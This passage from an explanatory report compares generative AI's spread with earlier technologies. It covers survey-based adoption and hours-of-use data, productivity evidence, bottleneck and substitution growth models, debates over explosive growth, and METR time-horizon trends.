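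New firms' advantage should be largest where customers can switch easily, as in translation or software. A new hospital, by contrast, needs a building, licensed staff and patients who trust it. Some rules also protect existing ways of working from new competitors. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, which would stop a new firm from selling such advice however good it was. Government departments have no competitors that could replace them.

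### Why organisations do not dissolve

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, think that some people expect sufficiently capable AI to make large organisations unnecessary because they misunderstand what organisations do. They describe markets, bureaucracies and AI as "social technologies", meaning systematic ways of rearranging relationships between people. All three also process information by reducing a complicated world to summaries that people can act on.

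What a summary leaves out can determine who gains. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Owners of grain elevators, the tall storage buildings, bought high-quality grain and mixed it with poorer grain until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how, because the system looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar quarrels over AI, which compresses information in ways even harder to describe.

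They also argue that bureaucracies frustrate people partly because they serve goals that cannot be measured on a common scale. A planning office, for example, has to decide quickly, hear the neighbours' objections and treat similar applications alike. AI could read the applications in seconds, but it could not work out how much delay to accept for a fair hearing, because that question has no correct answer. Officials settle for a compromise that is good enough. Adding AI would solve some of their problems, worsen others and create new ones.

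Farrell had made the historical version of this argument in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. He argued that technologies take a long time to put to use because they require social change, and people fight over which changes to make and who should benefit.

Some of the resulting friction is deliberate. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) points out that, to prevent tyranny, the US Constitution makes government power difficult to exercise. Officials' ability to object to an order is part of that protection. An AI that carried out every order immediately would remove a delay that many citizens want to keep.

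Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* argues that speculation about powerful AI helped inspire the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's project to cut the American bureaucracy. Replacing officials with AI looks like an obvious improvement to anyone who thinks a bureaucracy exists only to carry out its leader's wishes. Farrell and Shalizi say the project gave AI many open-ended tasks, often with very bad results.

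Their argument gives forecasters a reason to expect conflict, but no estimate of how long it will last. It also applies more strongly to governments than to businesses. A company has conflicting goals too, but it can go bankrupt, and a rival with fewer staff can take its customers even if the company never settles its internal disputes.

### Which delays remain

The table applies these arguments to the delays that slowed earlier technologies. "Removed" means most users in rich countries no longer face the delay, and "shortened" means it has shrunk for at least some important uses.

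| Historical delay | For AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for wires, or for an affordable computer | Removed | A new model can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day |
| Building enough capacity for heavy use | Shortened | Better chips can go into existing buildings, but Anthropic was still paying extra for scarce computing in 2026 |
| Learning to operate the technology | Shortened | AI accepts ordinary language, and GPT-5 chose between models for its users; O'Reilly shows how few had chosen for themselves |
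| Making a dependable product | Shortened | Reliability scores rose sharply during 2026, though models still misread images |
| Connecting it to existing equipment and records | Shortened | Agents can write the code, but OpenAI sent engineers to customers in 2025, and Healthcare Purchasing News still reports incompatible hospital data |
| Replacing old processes | Shortened, mainly for new firms | New firms have nothing to replace; evidence that they are displacing older ones is thin |
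| Learning what an organisation's staff know but have not written down | Untouched | Agents could in principle learn it on the job, but nobody has shown that this is faster across whole firms |
| Proving safety where errors are costly | Untouched for official approval; often bypassed by individuals | Doctors consult chatbots on their own, and Pendleton and colleagues find adoption outrunning safeguards |
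| Changing laws and public institutions | Untouched | Air traffic control remains outdated, and Kapoor and colleagues are still looking for ways to speed up drug trials |
| Settling who decides and who benefits | Untouched | Farrell and Shalizi argue that conflicting goals have no technical solution |

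## Measuring AI's spread on the same scale as earlier technologies

The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reported that about 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2024. Personal computers had reached only 20% three years after their mass-market launch, and the internet had reached about 20% after two. But the same survey implied that AI was helping with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Forecasters will therefore conclude either that AI is spreading at least twice as fast as the computer did or that it has barely started, depending on which result they use.

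### Repeating the 1984 question

In October 1984 the US Census Bureau asked workers whether they used a computer for their job. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, copied the question and replaced "a computer" with "Generative AI". They asked about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 in each round of an online survey, which now runs every quarter. They weight the answers so that the sample matches the Census Bureau's monthly survey in education, employment, occupation and other characteristics.

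People who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than average. To check for this, Bick and colleagues compared their results with a Pew survey that recruited people by postal address, including some without internet access. In February 2024, Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found 29% later that year, so any bias is probably small.

The researchers have since revised their early figures upwards. They first reported that 28.1% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in the third quarter of 2024. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the current version of the series, gives 33.3% for that quarter. The revision is larger than the growth over the following year, when the share rose to 37.4%. The newest figure, for the second quarter of 2026, is 45.2%. Comparing it with the original 28.1% would overstate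 the growth by about five percentage points.

### Occasional and daily users

By the broadest measure, which counts any use at work or elsewhere, generative AI adoption reached 54.6% of adults in 2025 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*).

AI's lead over the computer in workplace adoption is recent. In the original late-2024 figures, 27% of workers used AI two years after ChatGPT's release, and 25% used computers three years after the first IBM PC. Computers then took another nine years to reach 46%, while AI use at work rose from 31% to 45% in eighteen months.

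Daily use is much rarer. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026 version) reports that 10% of workers used AI every workday in late 2024. Gallup found 12% in autumn 2025, according to TechSpot. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Federal Reserve staff paper, puts the share at about 10% in early 2026. These figures may come from surveys with different questions, but they give no sign that daily use has grown as quickly as occasional use.

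### Share of working hours

Bick and colleagues estimate how much work involves AI by asking people how many days they used it in the past week and for roughly how long each day. Suppose someone who works 40 hours used AI on three days, for between one and four hours each day. AI then helped with between 3 and 12 of that person's hours, or 7.5% to 30%. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* uses the midpoint of the two bounds and counts zero hours for people who don't use AI.

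AI's share of working hours rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who had used AI in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Dividing the first share by the second gives the share of a typical weekly user's hours that involve AI. That rose only from about 15% to 16%, so most of the growth in AI's share of working hours came from new users.

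These hours are higher than Korinek and colleagues' estimate that AI is involved in 1.4% of all work. One likely reason is that people count a whole hour with a chatbot open, even if it helped with only part of what they did.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those involved AI. The share of workers who use AI exceeds 20% in four out of five occupations, but it exceeds 70% in only one out of six. It does not exceed 70% for any single task. Many people don't use AI even when many others doing nearly identical work do.

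Some of those gaps may close even if the technology doesn't improve. People with more experience of AI use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that they learn to use it on one task and then try it on others.

AI companies' records show what people do with AI, but they don't cover people who don't use it. They can also mislead about which occupations use AI. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task lists include it. A lawyer polishing a contract is doing legal work, but software that processes only the text may classify it as editing.

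The records are more useful for measuring delegation. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of Claude conversations in which the user handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that connected Claude to their software, 77% of uses were automated. Use also varies greatly between firms. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top tenth of its business customers generate 8.3 times as much output per user as typical ones.

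### Firms

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ even more. For late 2025, one survey estimated that about 18% of firms used AI, another found that 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and a third estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. TechInformed attributes the differences partly to what each survey counted and how its questions were worded.

All three could be correct. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 210. Only the large firm uses AI, and a third of its staff use it. Then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 23% of workers use it, and 70% work at a firm that has adopted it.

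The main official source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. According to TechInformed, the average for the second quarter was just over 21%, close to what firms had predicted six months earlier. In 2023, by contrast, firms expected much faster growth than occurred. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* shows that by August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI.

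A change in wording makes older readings from this survey hard to use. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve staff note, 2026). A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question but would have to answer yes to the new one.

In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the old survey question to estimate that AI use, weighted by employment, had fallen to 11%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, used the new question and found 32% for the period from November to January. Joining the two series would make AI use appear to triple within weeks.

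Most firms that have adopted AI use it in only a few functions, such as marketing, finance or human resources. 金融界 reports that relatively few use it in research and development, where it might contribute most to long-term growth.

### Spending

Data-centre builders are spending far ahead of the companies that use AI. According to 金融界, plans for new American data centres exceeded $1 trillion in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. The Federal Reserve researchers expect data-centre investment to reach an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, over 2% of GDP. About half of this investment goes on imports, which reduces the boost to American output. The spending reflects the use that builders expect, so it is weak evidence of current use.

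Customers' spending is a better measure of adoption. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $108 billion a year. Even if every customer were American, that would be about a third of 1% of American GDP. Steam engines accounted for a similar share of British national income in the early nineteenth century, when they barely affected national productivity. AI could already be adding more to productivity than steam did then, because its use is growing much faster.

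### Productivity and employment so far

In the second quarter of 2026, workers reported that AI saved them time equal to 2.2% of all working hours, up from 1.6% in 2024. Bick and colleagues used a model to estimate that an earlier saving of 1.4% could raise productivity by 1.1%. At the same ratio, a saving of 2.2% could raise it by about 1.7%, or roughly 0.5 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. The total potential gain is already more than twice the 0.66% that Acemoglu forecast for a whole decade.

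The gain may be much smaller in practice. Each worker estimates how much longer the week's work would have taken without AI, which is hard to judge. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some estimates assume people use all the time they save productively. Someone who finishes a report an hour early and goes home benefits from the free time but produces nothing extra for the employer. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that measured gains lagged behind the gains the executives perceived.

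Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI's effects on U.S. productivity and employment appear small so far. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They still expect large and lasting productivity gains eventually. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it can't reflect the more capable models released since.

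Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries account for most of the improvement in U.S. productivity since late 2022. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the national change. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, found that industries more exposed to AI also tended to have faster productivity growth in the past, so we cannot simply credit AI for their faster growth now.

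Imas disagreed in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, arguing in March 2026 that a large upward revision to the national data showed the first signs of gains from AI. The revision makes small effects more plausible, but we can't tell from a higher national total what caused it. The industry evidence is more informative, and it supports at most a modest effect.

The clearest sign of AI's effects in the labour market is among young workers. One study cited in the staff paper found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. The main cause seems to be less hiring rather than mass layoffs. If such workers made up 2% of the workforce, a 16% fall would reduce total employment by only about 0.3%, even if nobody found another job. A serious problem for new graduates could therefore barely affect the national unemployment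 rate.

### How the verdict depends on the measure

The table compares AI with earlier technologies on each measure. The starting dates are ChatGPT's release, the first IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commerce in 1995 and the first electrically driven factory machinery in 1883. Other starting dates, including those discussed earlier for AI, would change some of the gaps.

| Measure | AI | Earlier technologies | Is AI faster? |
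|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use it at all | 45% after 2 years (revised) | Computers: 20% after 3; internet: about 20% after 2 | Yes |
| Adults who use it outside work | 34% after 2 years | Computers at home: 5% after 3 | Yes, by far |
| Workers who use it for their job, early | 27% after 2 years (31–33% revised) | Computers: 25% after 3 | Yes, somewhat |
| Workers who use it for their job, latest | 45% after 3.5 years | Computers: 46% after 12; internet: 42% after 6 | Yes |
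| Workers who use it every day | About 10% after 3 years | No matching figure | Unknown |
| Firms that use it | 21% after 3.5 years | No matching figure | Unknown |
| Share of work that involves it | 6.3% of hours after 3.5 years | Electric motors: under 5% of factory power after 17 | Probably, but hours and horsepower are different things |
| Clear rise in national productivity | None after 3.5 years | Computers: about 15 years; electricity: about 36 | Too early to tell |

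The claim that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies is therefore well supported for the number of users, but nobody has shown whether it is true for daily use or use by firms. Bick and colleagues wrote their own questions about hours of use, so their comparison with computers covers only how many people used each technology.

### Common errors

A popular chart shows how long different products took to reach 100 million users. ChatGPT took about two months, while Instagram took more than two years. The chart doesn't account for growth in the number of people who could sign up. In 1995 fewer than 100 million people were online, so no website could have reached the mark. By late 2022, when ChatGPT launched, more than 5 billion were online, and 100 million was about 2% of them. Fast early growth can also fade, as it did for Threads, which gained users quickly at launch but then lost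 many of them.

Another error is to compare a free service with an expensive machine. An IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, so a family that bought one presumably expected to use it a lot, whereas someone can try ChatGPT out of curiosity and never return. This price difference probably explains much of AI's lead outside work, where 34% of adults used AI, compared with 5% for home computers. The early gap was much smaller at work, where employers paid for the computers. As Bick and colleagues point out, similar adoption rates do not imply similar benefits when one technology costs so much less.

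Forecasters can also mistake any use of AI for heavy use. Out of every 100 American workers, about 45 use generative AI for their job, 39 used it last week and roughly 10 use it every day. Together, the 100 workers use it in about 6% of their work hours and report saving 2% of their work hours. A forecaster who multiplies that 45% by the gain from an experiment in which everyone used AI for the whole task will greatly overestimate its effect.

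Finally, many comparisons leave out the phones and internet connections that already existed when AI arrived, which speed up first use but not reorganisation. Electricity had no such infrastructure to build on, and took more than 30 years to get from American cities to farms. Heavy use of AI, however, also needs new data centres and power supplies, and 金融界 reports that waiting times for some gas turbines have grown from two years to more than five.

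### Why small effects settle little

These figures don't surprise people who expect slow diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain from better AI to its effects on society. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and places it in the first years of a 50-year process. The productivity J-curve also predicts little or no measured gain while firms are still learning.

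Many people who expect fast change are not surprised either. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI first speeds up research inside AI companies, and the rest of the economy changes later. None of the surveys above measures the pace of that research. Rapid growth from a low base also looks small at first. If AI's contribution to output started at 0.1% and doubled every year, it would be 0.8% after three years and 12.8% after seven.

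Evidence favors one forecast over another only if it is more likely under that forecast. Suppose a forecaster considers slow and fast diffusion equally likely, and puts the chance of small effects by mid-2026 at 95% if diffusion is slow and 85% if it is fast. After seeing small effects, she should raise her probability of slow diffusion from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. The small effects seen so far count much more heavily against forecasts of a visible productivity boom or mass unemployment by now.

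### Readings that would separate the forecasts

The share of people who use AI at all will become less useful for judging between the two sides, because both expect it to keep rising. Hours of use are more informative. The next table projects the 6.3% from mid-2026 forward under three assumptions: it rises by as many percentage points a year as it has since late 2024, it grows by the same percentage a year as it has since then, or it doubles every year.

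| Share of work hours that involve AI | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising 1.5 points a year | 7.8% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| Rising 33% a year | 8.4% | 11.2% | 14.9% |
| Doubling every year | 12.6% | 25.2% | 50.4% |

The first two paths fit slow diffusion, and they will be hard to tell apart before 2029. A reading near 25% in 2028 would be strong evidence for the fast view.

A low reading would be harder to interpret, because the measure could fail just as AI becomes more important. If a manager spends five minutes giving an agent instructions and the agent then works alone for three hours, the survey would probably record only five minutes. Forecasters should therefore also watch how much work people delegate completely to AI, and firms' output per employee.

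National productivity figures could reveal a large effect from AI within a few years, but a small one could take decades to detect. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of *s* percentage points, and AI raises average growth by *g* points. The average over *n* years has a standard error of *s*/√*n*, so the rise reaches two standard errors after about (2*s*/*g*)² years. If *s* is 1.3, a rise of 1.3 points takes four years to detect, while a rise of 0.3 points takes about 75. Several more years of ordinary growth would therefore be evidence against an imminent boom, but would not show whether AI was adding 0.3 points or nothing.

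Comparing industries can help detect smaller effects. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in highly exposed sectors, such as finance and information, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. Because these sectors already had different trends, the gap has to widen faster than it did before 2022 to suggest an effect from AI. If AI's share of hours has doubled by the end of the decade but the gap has not widened, the time people say they save is probably not turning into output.

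If AI spreads slowly, its labour market effects will probably stay concentrated among new workers in a few occupations. Fast diffusion should eventually affect experienced workers too, first in professional and technical services, where firms already use AI most. Rising layoffs there would be stronger evidence of fast diffusion if job openings fell while output kept growing, because output falls in an ordinary recession.

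## Working out which differences change the forecast most

AI differs from electricity and the computer in dozens of ways, but most of them hardly matter for a forecast of national output. To find the ones that do, a forecaster can start with a simple calculation of AI's effect on output, vary the properties that distinguish AI from the earlier technology one at a time, and see how much the result changes.

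### The bottleneck formula

Suppose an insurer's employees spend half their time writing up claims and half visiting damaged homes, and every claim needs both. AI then takes over all the writing at no cost. If the employees spend the freed time visiting homes, they can settle twice as many claims. Better AI can't raise the number further, because someone still has to visit each home.

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. If production needs its tasks in fixed proportions and AI eliminates a share *s* of costs, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. The next table shows how much this adds to annual growth if the rise happens evenly over 10 or 30 years.

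| Share of costs that vanishes | Output multiplied by | Extra growth a year, over 10 years | Extra growth a year, over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7% | 2% |
| 80% | 5 | 17% | 5.5% |

Farming shows how much the timing matters. About 40% of American workers worked on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Moving that labour to other work could have raised output by a factor of about 1.6 according to the formula, but spread over a century, that is only about 0.5% a year.

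The formula assumes that people who lose their old tasks can do the remaining ones. If the insurer's writers can't assess storm damage, the insurer saves their wages but settles no more claims. The limit can also be too low, because the formula assumes that production methods stay the same. For a steam-powered factory, it would have included only the fuel saving of about 3% and left out the much larger gains from rearranging the floor around electric motors.

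### When one task can replace another

The insurer could also stop visiting most homes. Customers could send photographs, AI could estimate the damage, and inspectors could visit only the difficult cases. The tasks would then no longer be in fixed proportions, and the limit would rise.

Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily people switch to tasks that become cheaper. If σ is 0.5, making a task 10% cheaper relative to the others increases its use relative to them by about 5%. If AI makes its tasks *k* times cheaper, output is multiplied by

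*G* = (*s* *k*^(σ − 1) + 1 − *s*)^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes *k*^*s*. The table gives *G* when AI's tasks make up half of costs.

| σ | Tasks 10 times cheaper | Tasks 1,000 times cheaper | Tasks free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 5.5 | About 500 | No limit |

If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling however cheap AI becomes, but there is no ceiling if σ is 1 or above. Two forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do can therefore still disagree enormously about growth if they assume different values of σ.

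σ appears to have been below 1, at least for earlier technologies. When σ is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their income on something after it becomes cheaper, as they did with light.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, also assume a value below 1, and call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They measure how much automation contributed to past growth, then run two simulations of the future. In one, AI continues the pattern of the private business sector. In the other, AI breaks with the past, and automation spreads at the unusually fast pace of the computer sector. They call their simulations speculative, but conclude that weak links restrain the growth explosion.

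### Ranking the differences

In the next table's baseline, AI eliminates half of all costs over 30 years and tasks stay in fixed proportions. Each row changes one assumption, except the last, which changes two.

| Change from the baseline | Output multiplied by | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| People must check AI's work, so its tasks become only 3 times cheaper | 1.5 | 1.4% |
| Chips and power stay expensive, so its tasks become only 10 times cheaper | 1.8 | 2.0% |
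| No change | 2 | 2.3% |
| AI also speeds up research, adding 1 point a year to productivity growth | 2.7 | 3.4% |
| Some tasks can replace others (σ = 0.5) | 4 | 4.7% |
| AI takes over 80% of costs | 5 | 5.5% |
| The change takes 10 years | 2 | 7.2% for 10 years, then none |
| AI takes over 99% of costs | 100 | 17% |
| AI takes over 99% of costs within 10 years | 100 | 58% for 10 years, then none |

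For a forecast of output over several decades, the axes of difference rank roughly as follows:

1. How much human work AI can replace. The ceiling rises slowly at first and then very steeply: from 2 to 2.5 as the share goes from 50% to 60%, but from 10 to 100 as it goes from 90% to 99%.
2. Whether AI speeds up its own improvement, which could both raise that share and bring the change forward.
3. Whether AI speeds up research in general, which could keep raising growth after everyone has adopted it.
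4. How fast people and firms adopt AI. This moves up to second place in a ten-year forecast, but it hardly affects output in 2060 if adoption is complete by then.
5. How much checking AI needs and how much it costs to run.

If mistakes keep AI out of some work altogether, *s* is lower and reliability matters more than its row shows. The order also depends on what is being forecast. Running costs come last here, but they could be near the top in a forecast of who will control AI, because few companies can afford the computing.

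Forecasters usually have the best historical evidence about adoption and running costs, but the top three axes have no close precedent. Whether they compare AI to electricity or to software therefore matters less than it seems for a long-range forecast of output.

### Replacing labour across most tasks

Farm machinery replaced most of the labour in agriculture, and the workers moved to factories and offices. AI could eventually do factory and office work too. If it did, the workers it replaced would have fewer other jobs to move to, but production would also depend less on the number of workers.

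In Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Tom Davidson used this possibility to argue that AI could make growth much faster. For most of history, he argued, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. This loop broke around 1880, as richer families began having fewer children, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI could restore the loop, because a richer economy can build more AI systems, which produce more ideas.

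Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) identified three ways in which AI workers could cause such growth. Adding them would bring increasing returns to scale, meaning that an economy with twice as many workers and machines would produce more than twice as much, partly because it would have more ideas. The number of AI workers could also grow very quickly, since copying a program is much faster than raising and educating a child. And automating many tasks in a short time would by itself raise output sharply.

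They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth. Both they and Davidson define explosive growth as about 30% a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years. They concluded that this could happen if AI can broadly replace human labour, but gave no date. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls both studies useful thought experiments with limited methods.

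The bottleneck formula seems to contradict them, since human labour is only about 60% of costs, and removing all of it would multiply output by 2.5. But the remaining costs are mostly those of machines and buildings, and in a fully automated economy machines could make those too. Output would then grow about as fast as the stock of machines:

growth = *i*/*v* − *d*

Here *i* is the share of output that people invest, *v* is the value of the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. If *i* is 20%, *v* is 3 and *d* is 5%, growth is a little under 2%. Raising investment to 60% of output raises growth to 15%. If the economy also concentrates on products that need less capital, so that *v* falls to 1, growth reaches 55%. In today's economy, a shortage of workers would make further investment unprofitable long before growth reached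 that rate.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* makes a far more detailed version of this calculation, using American data on what each industry buys from the others. It finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year by concentrating on the industries that matter most for reproducing itself, even with no other improvement in technology. This is a maximum rate because it doesn't allow for opposition to new mines and factories, or for people wanting to consume most of what the economy produces.

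Growth might speed up well before full automation. In a model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of them. If tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, this growth could not last long. Eliminating 30% of costs could raise output by 43% in total, and growth of 20% a year would reach that limit in two years. The model's result therefore depends on other assumptions, presumably including heavy investment in more AI workers.

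In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu also points out that growth sped up greatly after people took up farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, so an acceleration of this size is "something of a historical norm". This history is evidence that such an acceleration can happen, but it is almost no help in predicting when. If accelerations came at random, at an average rate of two in 10,000 years, the chance of another in any 15-year period would be about 0.3%, so a forecaster who expects one by 2041 has to rely on evidence about AI.

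### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026) accept much of this theory in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They show that a standard textbook growth model can produce explosive growth with ordinary-looking numbers, and they think the explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. But they consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and call 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

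They advise thinking about the level of income before the growth rate. For an economy to double in 15 years, it has to grow by 4.7% a year. To become ten times as large in that time, it has to grow by 16.6% a year, a rate that would make it a hundred times as large in 30 years. Slow early growth has to be made up later. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, doubling by the fifteenth would take 6.1% a year for the remaining ten.

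The bottleneck formula gives the share of costs that AI would have to eliminate to reach each of the two growth rates. If growth without AI would be 2% a year and tasks are used in fixed proportions, AI would have to eliminate about 30% of costs for total growth to average 4.5% a year over 15 years, and about 68% for it to average 10%. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, the shares fall to about 17% and 43%. Growth of 10% therefore looks far-fetched to someone who thinks tasks can rarely replace one another, but only ambitious to someone who thinks they often can.

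Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces, and not on personal services, scarce materials or other things that still need human work.
- Firms invest enough to produce the extra output, and someone buys it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the gain.
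- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

If each of the five assumptions had a 60% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about 8%. They aren't independent, because AI that could automate research would probably also automate other work faster. The last assumption may not be necessary, since *The AI Industrial Explosion* gets its doubling time without assuming further progress in technology. But it is hard to see how engineers would reach full automation within 15 years unless AI did much of the research.

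The assumption about buyers has received less attention than the others. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would increase the share of output that goes to investment. The consumer market would then shrink relative to the economy, and AI companies might earn too little from it to keep innovating. In the example above, 15% growth required investing 60% of output, leaving only 40% for households and governments. Investors might accept that for a while if they expected much higher consumption later, so the argument gives more reason to doubt that explosive growth would last than that it could start.

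Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet shows that they are serious, but it doesn't fully test their claim, because they would win even if growth reached 12%, a rate they consider extremely unlikely.

They think many people in the AI industry overestimate growth by extrapolating from their own surroundings. An engineer whose work has changed completely in a year may assume that a hospital or building site is changing just as fast. This is plausible, and the usage surveys support it, but it explains why people might be wrong without showing that they are. The dispute is mostly about how soon AI could replace labour in nearly all tasks, including physical ones, and comparisons with earlier technologies cannot settle that.

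### Speeding up research in general

Some inventions raise growth only while people are adopting them. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. The bulb left output per hour permanently higher, but productivity growth returned to its old rate once everyone had one. The dynamo and the microscope raised growth for longer, the dynamo because it kept prompting new inventions and the microscope because it improved research itself.

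The difference between a one-time gain in output and a lasting increase in growth becomes large over time. Suppose one technology raises output by 10% over ten years and then adds nothing, while another permanently raises the annual growth rate by half a percentage point. The first is ahead for about 19 years, after which the second leads by a growing margin. Forecasters can therefore largely ignore AI's effect on growth through research when forecasting for 2035, but not for 2060.

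Computers give us a reason not to expect too much from AI. They sped up calculation in almost every science, yet American labour productivity grew by only 1.0% a year from 2008 to 2017. One possible reason is that new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so faster research may only keep growth where it is. Another possible reason is that calculation was a small part of most research. AI can also read papers, propose hypotheses, write code and analyse results, so it covers a much larger share of the work.

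As AI makes those steps easier, testing is likely to become the bottleneck. If AI can propose hypotheses much faster than laboratories can run experiments, untested hypotheses will pile up.

Research can speed up even as the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory used to produce ten hypotheses a month and test eight, and with AI it produces twenty and tests ten. Its backlog grows by ten a month instead of two, but it completes 25% more tests. It may do better still if it can choose the ten most promising hypotheses to test.

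The size of the bottleneck varies between fields. A computer can check a formal proof, but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. If a project takes 12 months and experiments account for 8 of them, making everything else instant still leaves 8 months of work. Faster research therefore depends partly on automated laboratories, better simulations and quicker trials. Economic growth also depends on which fields speed up, since a tenfold increase in new theorems would probably raise output less than a modest improvement in batteries.

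### AI that improves AI

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people have still done most of the thinking. With recursive self-improvement, AI would do the research that makes better AI, which would then do that research faster.

Small differences in the feedback have very large effects, so forecasters who disagree slightly about it can reach very different results. Suppose some measure of AI's ability doubles in 3.6 months. If every later doubling takes just as long, ability grows about a thousandfold in three years. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, it grows about 150-fold. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within the same three years, though shortages of chips and power would prevent that in practice.

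The 3.6-month figure comes from METR, which measures AI models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

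The trend has held up well under outside checks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong too.

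A tenfold increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but not the recent progress, because the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

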